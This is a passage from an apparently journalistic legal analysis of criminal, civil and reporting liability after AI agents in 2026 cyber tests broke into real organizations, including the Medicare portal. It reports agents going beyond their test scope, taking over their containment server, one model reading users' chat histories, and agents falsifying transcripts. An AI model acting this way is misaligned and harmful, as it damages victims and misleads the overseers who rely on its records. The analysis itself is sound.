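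The same point came up when Anthropic disclosed its cases. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told the Associated Press that nobody should be surprised when an AI given a goal and left to choose its methods goes beyond the intended scope. Gan wants more attention to governing the organizations behind the models (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Willison wrote that testing models' ability to attack computers had become "a spectacularly risky business" and that every lab needed to watch its sandboxes closely.

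Anthropic has partly answered this criticism. In July it said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a rule for deciding what to fix, and a court would not necessarily treat it as an admission of fault. In its statement, by contrast, Meta named Irregular as the source of the misconfiguration and did not criticize its own supervision of the test.

### Criminal law when no person intended the break-in

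In criminal law, computer offences generally depend on what a person intended or knew. The law firm Sparke Helmore considered how Australian law might apply if breaches like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July had a link to Australia. It identified two offences in the federal Criminal Code: unauthorized modification of data held in a computer (section 477.2) and unauthorized access to, or modification of, restricted data (section 478.1). In the firm's opinion, intention could be difficult to prove where a model acted of its own accord or outside its parameters. Gathering evidence from another country would add to the difficulty.

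The wording of both sections raises further problems in the Medicare case. The accused must have known that the access or modification was unauthorized. Under section 478.1, data counts as restricted only if an access control system protects it, so prosecutors would have to show that one protected the internal files the agent read. Novaknown notes that the portal's reporting tool was open to anonymous users. Creating the small test file probably counts as a modification, because the Code's definition includes adding data. But section 477.2 also requires recklessness about whether the change would impair access to data, or the data's reliability, security or operation.

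Both companies and individuals can commit these offences. Under the Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing, for example, that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. That would still be hard to prove when the agent was assigned to look up medical spending.

American law has a similar gap. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. An AI company intends to run its model, but in these incidents the model chose the target. A prosecutor could argue that a company that runs an agent with hacking tools is responsible for which computers it enters, and the company could answer that nobody there meant it to enter that one. Some of the Act's offences require only recklessness about damage, or no fault regarding it, but they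 also require intentional access.

Claude is not a legal person, so Opus 4.7's written recognition that its target was real can't stand in for the intention that a prosecutor must prove on the part of Anthropic or its staff. For the same reason, whether a model defeated a barrier or found an open connection makes little direct difference to these offences, though it could be evidence of what the staff knew.

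### Civil claims

A claimant suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable loss, but does not have to prove intent. Courts often restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. Blaming the test setup could hurt the companies that do so, because a court would probably find it easier to recognize carelessness in an unchecked internet connection than in the training of a model. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the loss was unforeseeable, because it resumed its cyber tests in July when its security staff already knew that agents had taken control of the server meant to contain them.

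Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, typically by showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. They would again have to prove that the access was intentional. They cannot use the Act to sue over negligently designed software, and a developer might argue that this rules out a claim about a badly trained model.

Under a California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This largely answers Nishan Mills's concern, at least in California's courts. The defendant can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or argue that somebody else shared the fault, as Anthropic and Irregular could each argue about the other.

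Australians have a separate right to sue for serious invasions of privacy. Sparke Helmore thinks a breach of this kind is likely to involve misuse of personal information, but that an individual might be unable to get evidence of what the AI company did or to prove recklessness. It suggests using court procedures such as subpoenas to get the company's records. The Medicare breach would be a poor test of this right, since no evidence has emerged that the agent reached anyone's personal information. Opus 4.7's attack, in which it read users' chat histories, would be a better test if any of those users were Australian.

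Victims of a breach can also face legal risk under privacy law. Australian organizations that hold personal information must take reasonable steps to protect it from unauthorized access, whoever the intruder is. The Record made a similar point about Britain and Europe, where copying production data could create legal risks for both Anthropic and the company the data came from.

### Duties to report

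California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute defines the term narrowly, so a model breaking into a government server does not necessarily qualify. Three of the four categories of incident require death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 intrusions is known to have caused any of these harms.

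The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident is the best candidate, because OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts during a test of hacking ability, but it is debatable whether this showed the required increase in risk. Based on public information, the Irregular cases do not seem to qualify, since Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions and the other companies have described none. The Medicare breach does not seem to qualify either.

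SB 53 could still apply through its safety framework requirement. Large developers must publish a framework that addresses, among other things, the risk of models evading oversight during internal use. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The public can't easily check whether any company has reported an incident, because the law exempts these reports from disclosure under the California Public Records Act.

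The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a break-in that copied personal data might count. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model is on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exception covers Irregular's tests, which took place on the real internet by accident.

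European data protection law sets a stricter deadline, but it generally applies to the organization responsible for the data. That organization must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Australia similarly requires organizations to assess suspected breaches promptly, according to Sparke Helmore. A victim can't report or assess an intrusion until it knows about it.

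None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia that its server had a flaw. Noetel argued in July that disclosure should not remain voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since supported a reporting duty.

### Referrals and government responses

According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed its agent's activity at Hugging Face only well after the FBI had been alerted. McKay writes that Google reportedly thought it important to notify federal authorities about Gemini's break-ins, and finds this hard to reconcile with Google's decision not to tell the public. The two decisions are compatible if Google saw the break-ins as a security matter for the authorities and the victims, but Cable criticized that approach.

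A report to the police does not establish that anyone committed an offence. The Australian government wants to bring charges if possible, but at the end of September it was still working out who was legally responsible for the Medicare breach. In July and again in August, Anthropic and Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about police contact and legal action.

Officials elsewhere had taken an interest by the end of July. SBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on the incidents, though a briefing is not necessarily a formal report under the AI Act. In the United States, President Donald Trump told reporters, "We're looking at controls."
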